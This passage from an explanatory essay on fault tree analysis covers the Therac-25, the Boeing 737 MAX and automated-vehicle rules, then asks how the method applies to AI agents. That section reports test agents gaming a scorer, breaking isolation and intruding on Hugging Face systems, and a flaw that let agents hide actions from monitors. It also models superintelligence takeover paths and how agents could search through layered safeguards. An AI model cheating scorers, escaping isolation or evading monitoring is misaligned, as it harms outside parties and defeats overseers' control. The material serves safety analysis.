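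Testing could not have supported such low figures. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 10⁻³ per hour. If the 4 × 10⁻⁹ figure was also a rate per hour, demonstrating it this way would take 750 million hours without failure.

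If all eleven machines had run for 2,000 hours a year from early 1983 to early 1987, six overdoses in 88,000 hours would be a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 17,000 times the estimate for the wrong mode. The true rate was probably higher, because some machines entered service later.

The software flaws behind the accidents included *race conditions*, in which the outcome depends on which of two tasks reaches shared data first. A race condition involves neither wear nor broken hardware, so the 1983 assumptions excluded it. The tree's reassuring probabilities would have been the same with or without these flaws, so the tree was not evidence that the software was safe.

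The Therac-20 contained the same software error that was involved in the Therac-25 deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. On the Therac-20, an overdose through this path requires both that the software error takes effect (E) and that the interlocks fail (I), written E · I, while on the Therac-25 it requires only E. A fault tree that included residual software errors would have shown that removing the interlocks created a minimal cut set with one member.

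After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, modified it and told users that safety had improved. In February 1986, it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. It gave the clinic in Tyler a similar answer in March, and a second patient there received an overdose three weeks after the first. The record doesn't show that the fault tree made AECL so certain, but the tree gave it no reason to doubt its conclusions. Leveson and Turner note that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the machine safe.

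*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a different analysis that AECL carried out after the accidents, which combined FMEA, fault trees and an outside consultant's inspection of the code. This time, AECL assigned every software event a generic failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the software's past performance. The paper compares this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car.

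With the crude number, the analysis at least counted the software as a serious source of risk. Suppose the machine is allowed to cause at most one overdose per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the software selects the wrong energy at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the machine needs an independent interlock that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the rate is 10⁻¹¹ per hour, the machine appears to need no interlock.

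The later analysis called for ten hardware changes. The most significant were interlocks to back up the software's control of electron scanning and beam energy. The consultant found no faulty execution path in either function, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence, so AECL didn't rely on the inspection alone.

### Boeing 737 MAX

AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 was unsound. For the Boeing 737 MAX, an assumption about pilots meant that the rules didn't require a fault tree for a dangerous failure.

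The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, when a sensor indicated that the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. It operated only during manual flight with the flaps up, and it used one sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both flights crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

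During development, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not have. According to KNKT, the Indonesian agency that investigated the Lion Air accident, Boeing assumed that the crew would respond correctly within three seconds and control the aircraft with the control column alone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists related assumptions, including that pilots would readily recognise the problem and immediately trim away the extra force on the column. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration.

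On this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major". The class affected both the permitted probability and the analysis required:

| Class | Usual limit per flight hour | Fault tree and FMEA required, according to KNKT |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | No |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |

The "major" classification also affected the design. A single sensor that gives a dangerously wrong reading once per 100,000 hours just meets the limit for a major failure, but exceeds the limit for a hazardous one by a factor of 100. KNKT found that Boeing could have given MCAS redundant sensor inputs, but the "major" classification did not require them.

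The reasoning was circular. Boeing assumed that pilots would cope, so it classified the failure as major, and that classification didn't require the analyses that might have challenged the assumption.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor's reading also made the control column shake continuously and triggered warnings that speed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the NTSB, neither the tests nor the safety assessment covered the combined effect of these alerts. Boeing told the NTSB that its tests included MCAS movement to the maximum, but KNKT found that the tests never included the full 2.5 degrees that the final design allowed.

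The following reconstruction separates what the tests covered from what they left out:

```
Aircraft enters a dive the crew cannot stop
└─ AND
   ├─ MCAS repeatedly pushes the nose down
   │  └─ A: angle-of-attack sensor reads far too high
   └─ crew does not counter MCAS in time
      └─ OR
         ├─ H: crew mishandles a stabiliser fault with no other alerts
         └─ AND
            ├─ A: angle-of-attack sensor reads far too high
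            └─ C: crew can't find the right response among the alerts
```

The minimal cut sets are {A, H} and {A, C}. The simulator tests provided evidence about H, but the accidents involved C. The sensor fault activated MCAS and also made the crew less reliable as a back-up.

Suppose A has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and H has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The first cut set then has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, just within the limit for a catastrophic failure. Investigators examined three flights with the sensor fault, and two of them crashed. The formula BMW used for its sensors gives C an estimated probability of (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The second cut set then has a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 6,000 times the limit. This estimate of C is probably too high, because investigators examined these flights only as a result of the crashes. Even if C had a probability of 0.01, the rate would be 100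 times the limit.

On the Lion Air aircraft, A also had an indirect cause. The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. The company had no written procedure for the test equipment it used, and the engineer who fitted the sensor didn't record the test values needed to confirm that it was accurate.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, found another reason this connection received too little attention. Certification of a modified aircraft concentrated on the changes and the areas they affected. MCAS didn't change the angle-of-attack sensors from the previous 737, so they fell outside that focus. The review recommended examining areas that affect a change as well. Reuters reported that the review also found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a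 complete and integrated function.

An advisory board reviewing the redesigned MCAS later asked Boeing for its final fault trees. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board accepted an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020. Boeing also had to explain how its analysis of the whole aircraft fitted with its analyses of individual systems.

### Are the numbers worth having?

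Supporters of numerical fault trees can cite both cases. AECL's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹ was unjustified, but because it was written down, someone could ask where it came from. In the 737 MAX assessment, Boeing treated the crew as completely reliable, which amounts to giving crew failure a probability of zero. According to KNKT, the rules didn't include human error in the probability calculation. If analysts had been required to enter a number for it, they would have had to justify that number with more than the assumption that trained pilots follow procedures.

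The probability of crew error would have been hard to estimate. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. But an analyst could still have tried several values to show how much the design relied on the pilots. For example, with a sensor fault rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the crew could fail to recover from no more than one fault in 10,000 without exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures.

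Numbers that are too rough to predict accidents can still be useful for ranking failure paths. In the drone tree without a take-off check, the stale database remains the largest problem unless its estimate is more than 100 times too high. The analysts who reassessed the Therac-25 also considered fault trees valuable for showing failure paths and their relative importance, even though the software failure rate was uncertain.

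But a ranking is robust only against moderate errors. In AECL's first tree, computer errors would have ranked near the bottom because the analysis left out nearly everything that could cause them.

Critics also object that a precise result hides uncertainty. Writing 4 × 10⁻⁹ suggests that the analyst could distinguish it from 5 × 10⁻⁹. If a cut set contains five events and the probability estimate for each could be three times too high or too low, the product of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in either direction. An analyst can report that range, but a manager comparing the result with a limit may look only at the central figure.

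The limit can also influence the analysis. An analyst whose result is slightly above the limit has a reason to re-examine the most pessimistic assumptions, but has less reason to keep looking for missing causes once the result is acceptable. If the analyst finds more overestimates than underestimates as a result, the final number will tend to be too low, even if every correction is justified.

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Drew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a related problem, which they call *probative blindness*, in which safety work gives people more confidence than its findings about the system justify. This can happen without carelessness or dishonesty. A team may spend months on a fault tree and feel reassured by the effort, even though no possible finding would have changed the design.

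One precaution is to write down, before the analysis, which results would lead to a design change or a delay. Another is to assign someone to look for evidence against the claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for building safety cases for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. The procedure includes searching the system's documents for evidence that supports each goal at the bottom of the safety case diagram. This can reveal unsupported goals, which Yu and colleagues want engineers to address. But the procedure has no explicit step for seeking contrary evidence, so an engineer could complete it without looking for a test result that contradicts a goal.

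### What UN vehicle rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems such as BMW's traffic-jam system. A 2022 amendment raised its speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. Manufacturers must analyse the system both from hazards down to the design and from the design up to hazards, and let the approval authority inspect the analysis. They may use a fault tree, FMEA, STPA or a similar method, so a fault tree is optional.

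The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted newer UN rules covering fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It voted twice, on identical sets of rules, because countries belong to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

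Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists these further requirements:

- an audited safety management system for the system's whole life cycle
- credible test environments, including simulations
- continuous monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road
- a device that stores safety-relevant data
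- driving performance at least as good as a competent human driver's

Manufacturers must also document a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes the version for the 1998 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a UN session in March 2026, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A draft guidance document explains the safety case requirements without adding obligations.

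As of early October 2026, the regulation under the 1958 agreement has been adopted but is apparently not yet in force. An official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. January is more plausible because the 1958 agreement gives member countries six months to object.

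Approval authorities will therefore have to judge arguments as well as test results. A manufacturer that uses a fault tree will first have to turn "competent human driver" into a permitted accident rate, as BMW's engineers did in their example. Monitoring can then provide evidence about the tree's probabilities and reveal missing paths, provided engineers compare each reported incident with the tree rather than only counting them.

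## Can the method be applied to general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose AI agent is a program, built on a large AI model, that works on a task by itself. It writes and runs code, operates other software and uses the results to choose its next step. It has no fixed function such as braking or landing, but researchers have tried to apply fault trees and related methods to such systems, and to more capable ones that don't yet exist.

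### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, start from a hypothetical AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Repeated improvement, known as *takeoff*, makes it superintelligent and gives it enough of an advantage to take control from humanity. The top event is a global catastrophe, and six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

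```
Superintelligent AI causes a global catastrophe
└─ AND
   ├─ AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
   │     ├─ people create a seed AI
   │     └─ containment fails
   └─ AI acts unsafely
      └─ AND
         ├─ human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ AI does not make its own goals safe
         └─ nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely
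```

Some of these conditions branch further. For example, people could create a seed AI through a new design or by emulating a human brain. Emulation requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. The basic events include "theory failure", such as choosing a goal that turns out to be unsafe, and "implementation failure", such as a coding error. Several branches end in a catch-all event labelled "other".

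Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the values too uncertain. Some conditions also have no failure rate. For example, superintelligence through self-improvement is either possible or not, so a probability for it would express an analyst's uncertainty rather than how often something happens.

The choice of gates is also uncertain. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they write *and* instead, which fits their definition of containment better because either barrier would be enough to prevent a decisive advantage. If each barrier fails independently with probability 0.1, the probability that containment fails is 0.19 with an OR gate and 0.01 with an AND gate.

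Elsewhere they deliberately leave the choice of gate open, using the label "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay the same as it improves itself. Nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or all four are necessary. If each fails independently with a probability of 0.1, the probability that the built-in measures fail as a whole is 0.0001 if one is enough (an AND gate) and 0.34, more than 3,000 times higher, if all are necessary (an OR gate).

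Barrett and Baum also draw arrows from possible interventions to the events they could influence. For instance, a board that reviews risky research could stop a project from building a seed AI or require it to use containment. They note that a board might overlook a secret project. Missing the project would remove both protections at once, so in a fault tree it would be a repeated event, like the drone's stale database.

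### Probabilistic risk assessment without a single top event

The nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are and how severe they would be. Fault trees are a standard tool for this. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI and includes a workbook for applying it.

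Their framework has no single top event. Analysts trace pathways from a system's capabilities, knowledge and "affordances" (the connections and surroundings that let it act) to harm to individuals, society or the biosphere. They work both forward from the system and backward from the harm, as NASA's handbook recommends for fault trees and FMEA.

The closest equivalent to basic events is a list of specific hazards at the most detailed of five levels. Wisakanto and colleagues supply examples and expect analysts to add more. "Propagation operators" describe how a risk accumulates, changes or grows as it spreads. An analyst can't derive minimal cut sets from these descriptions because they lack the exact logic of a gate.

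To find hazards, the analyst raises one property of the system to its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. This resembles calculating the Birnbaum importance of a single event. Changing one property at a time can miss hazards that arise from combinations, so the analyst looks for interactions in a separate step.

The analyst also considers hazards in which the system fails at something people want, as when a detector misses a pedestrian, and hazards in which it successfully does something nobody wants. The two road-vehicle standards deal mostly with the first kind.

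Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are hardly any historical data for calculating precise probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they deliberately favour breadth over depth.

They give two reasons why ordinary fault trees can fall short. First, engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. This objection is limited because an analyst can treat the whole network as one basic event, as Pai did with the airport sign detector. The second reason is harder to answer. An AI system can find new ways to fail while it is operating, so its failures may not follow the paths in the tree.

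### From an impossible test to an intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software security flaws broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

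The path began with a mistake in the test that made some tasks impossible, because the agents could not exploit the specified flaw. Many agents, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for another way to get a passing score. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained an answer. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to evade.

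The following reconstruction starts from a requirement that agents under test shall not intrude on outside systems:

```
Agents under test intrude on another company's systems
└─ AND
   ├─ agents look for a way to cheat the scorer
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ AND
   │     │  ├─ I: task is impossible
   │     │  └─ G: agents pursue a passing score regardless
   │     └─ O: agents cheat for another reason
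   ├─ S: isolation fails
   └─ M: nobody stops the agents in time
```

The minimal cut sets are {I, G, S, M} and {O, S, M}. The first is an indirect path because it includes I, an impossible test question, which has no evident safety role. Repairing the tasks would remove the first cut set but leave the second, since agents can have other reasons to cheat.

The chain could have broken at G if the agents had reported that the task was impossible. Under the "no miracles" rule, however, an analyst should not rely on that. If training rewards an agent for high scores, the analyst should assume that the agent keeps pursuing them.

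METR's account of the motive is a judgement based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read this material, and those tools were often unreliable. The material was also missing a small part of the activity.

METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these should establish whether the misbehaviour resulted from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Answering these questions would mean expanding G in the fault tree instead of leaving it as a basic event.

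Probably no one would have drawn this tree beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different case, in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. An analyst can similarly extend a fault tree after each unexpected failure, but only if people can recover from that failure.

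### Shared causes among safeguards

Parts of the method apply to AI agents. The top event has to be specific enough to tell whether it happened, so "an agent in training reaches the internet" works, while "the agent causes harm" is too vague. An analyst can then list the safeguards that should prevent the event and look for anything they have in common.

OpenAI has taken some steps of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company relies on monitoring, security measures and *alignment*, which means training a model to be less likely to take harmful or unauthorised actions. After the intrusion, the company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, which could have been a common cause of failure.

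A less obvious shared cause connects alignment with monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Suppose A means that the agent attempts something harmful, M that the monitor misses it for an unrelated reason, and H that training has taught the agent both to attempt it and to conceal the attempt. If H is enough to defeat the monitor, the expression is

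(A + H) · (M + H) = H + A · M

so H is a minimal cut set with one member. An analyst who measured the monitor's miss rate only on agents that state their intentions would not notice it.

### Agents that search for gaps

A general-purpose agent that customers can use for almost any task has no operational design domain comparable to a car's. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case is tied to a given context. For such an agent, that context is hard to specify.

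Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also receive an updated version without notice. The premise that the tree matches the system in use can then become false even though the company has changed nothing.

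Few of the basic events have a measurable rate. A benchmark can show that an agent is able to do something harmful, but not how often it will. Incident records often don't identify what part AI played. Experts can supply estimates, but they need data from tests or incidents to calibrate those estimates.

Even accurate rates can give the wrong answer when an agent searches for a way through. Suppose three safeguards each fail to stop 1% of the methods that an agent might try, and their gaps are unrelated. A method chosen at random gets past all three with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. But that is the probability for one attempt. After N different attempts, the probability that at least one has succeeded is

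1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

which is about 10% for 100,000 attempts and 63% for a million.

The search is much shorter if the agent can work on the safeguards one at a time and can tell when it has passed one. It then needs an average of 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total instead of a million. The safeguards' gaps are still independent, but multiplying the three failure rates no longer describes the risk because the agent can build on each partial success. Agents that share their findings can also divide the work. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

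A safeguard that reacts to failed attempts changes this calculation. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that stops the agent for good. The agent's chance of passing one safeguard before an alarm is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

and its chance of passing all three is about 0.13. If the alarm catches 10% of failed attempts, the chance of passing all three falls to about 0.0008. Without an alarm, an agent with enough time would almost certainly succeed.

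However, the alarm has to work quickly, because an agent can make many attempts in an hour. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The monitor can also have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

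### What developers have published

The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out "systemic risk modelling" with state-of-the-art methods, but doesn't define those methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a process for assessing and reducing systemic risks from deployed models and from some internal uses in which a model might circumvent oversight. It is unclear whether any developer has published a fault tree for one of its own models.

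By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of several new processes and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. The company intends multiple layers of protection to reduce dependence on any one safeguard, and no longer considers isolation sufficient by itself. A fault tree analyst would next ask which failures could defeat several of those layers together.

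The research stage suits a fault tree best. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 without internet access, after a pause that followed a separate incident in September. Removing internet access gives the analyst a boundary, somewhat like an operational design domain. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which provides evidence about the basic events. Before training resumed, these teams found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. The teams' failures to break out are weaker evidence, because a more capable model might succeed.

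Once an agent works on a customer's computer with access to email and the internet, that boundary is gone.

### Discipline or borrowed authority?

The case for breaking down the risk doesn't depend on good numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that building a model is useful before anyone quantifies it, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and steps on which a whole path depends. Barrett and Baum's "AND/OR?" gates support this by turning a general disagreement about AI safety into the specific question of whether one safety measure would be enough.

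The argument against applying the method to general-purpose agents is that a fault tree can make guesses look like engineering. Suppose an analyst assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of Barrett and Baum's six conditions. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Another analyst who assigns 0.7 to each gets 11.8%, more than seven times as much. Neither could show that the other is wrong about any single condition, yet both could present their result as the output of an established method.

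Jackson and colleagues share much of this concern, although they favour quantitative models. They report no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits each kind of AI risk. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues call this assumption "rarely justified", because an AI model that is good at one step of a cyberattack is likely to be good at others. Ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated, so accounting for every correlation soon requires more data than anyone has. Some workshop participants warned that extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

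Nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they describe, since those haven't happened. Many also cover only a few scenarios, so they provide a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help developers choose what to fix first, but it can't support a claim that the risk is below some limit.

Some researchers have used language models in place of scarce human experts to produce estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that this could be circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

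One suggestion is to use several models with different structures and compare the results. Two teams might disagree about the expected damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and that agreement could be enough for a decision. But the agreement is weak evidence if both teams consulted the same experts or relied on the same benchmark.
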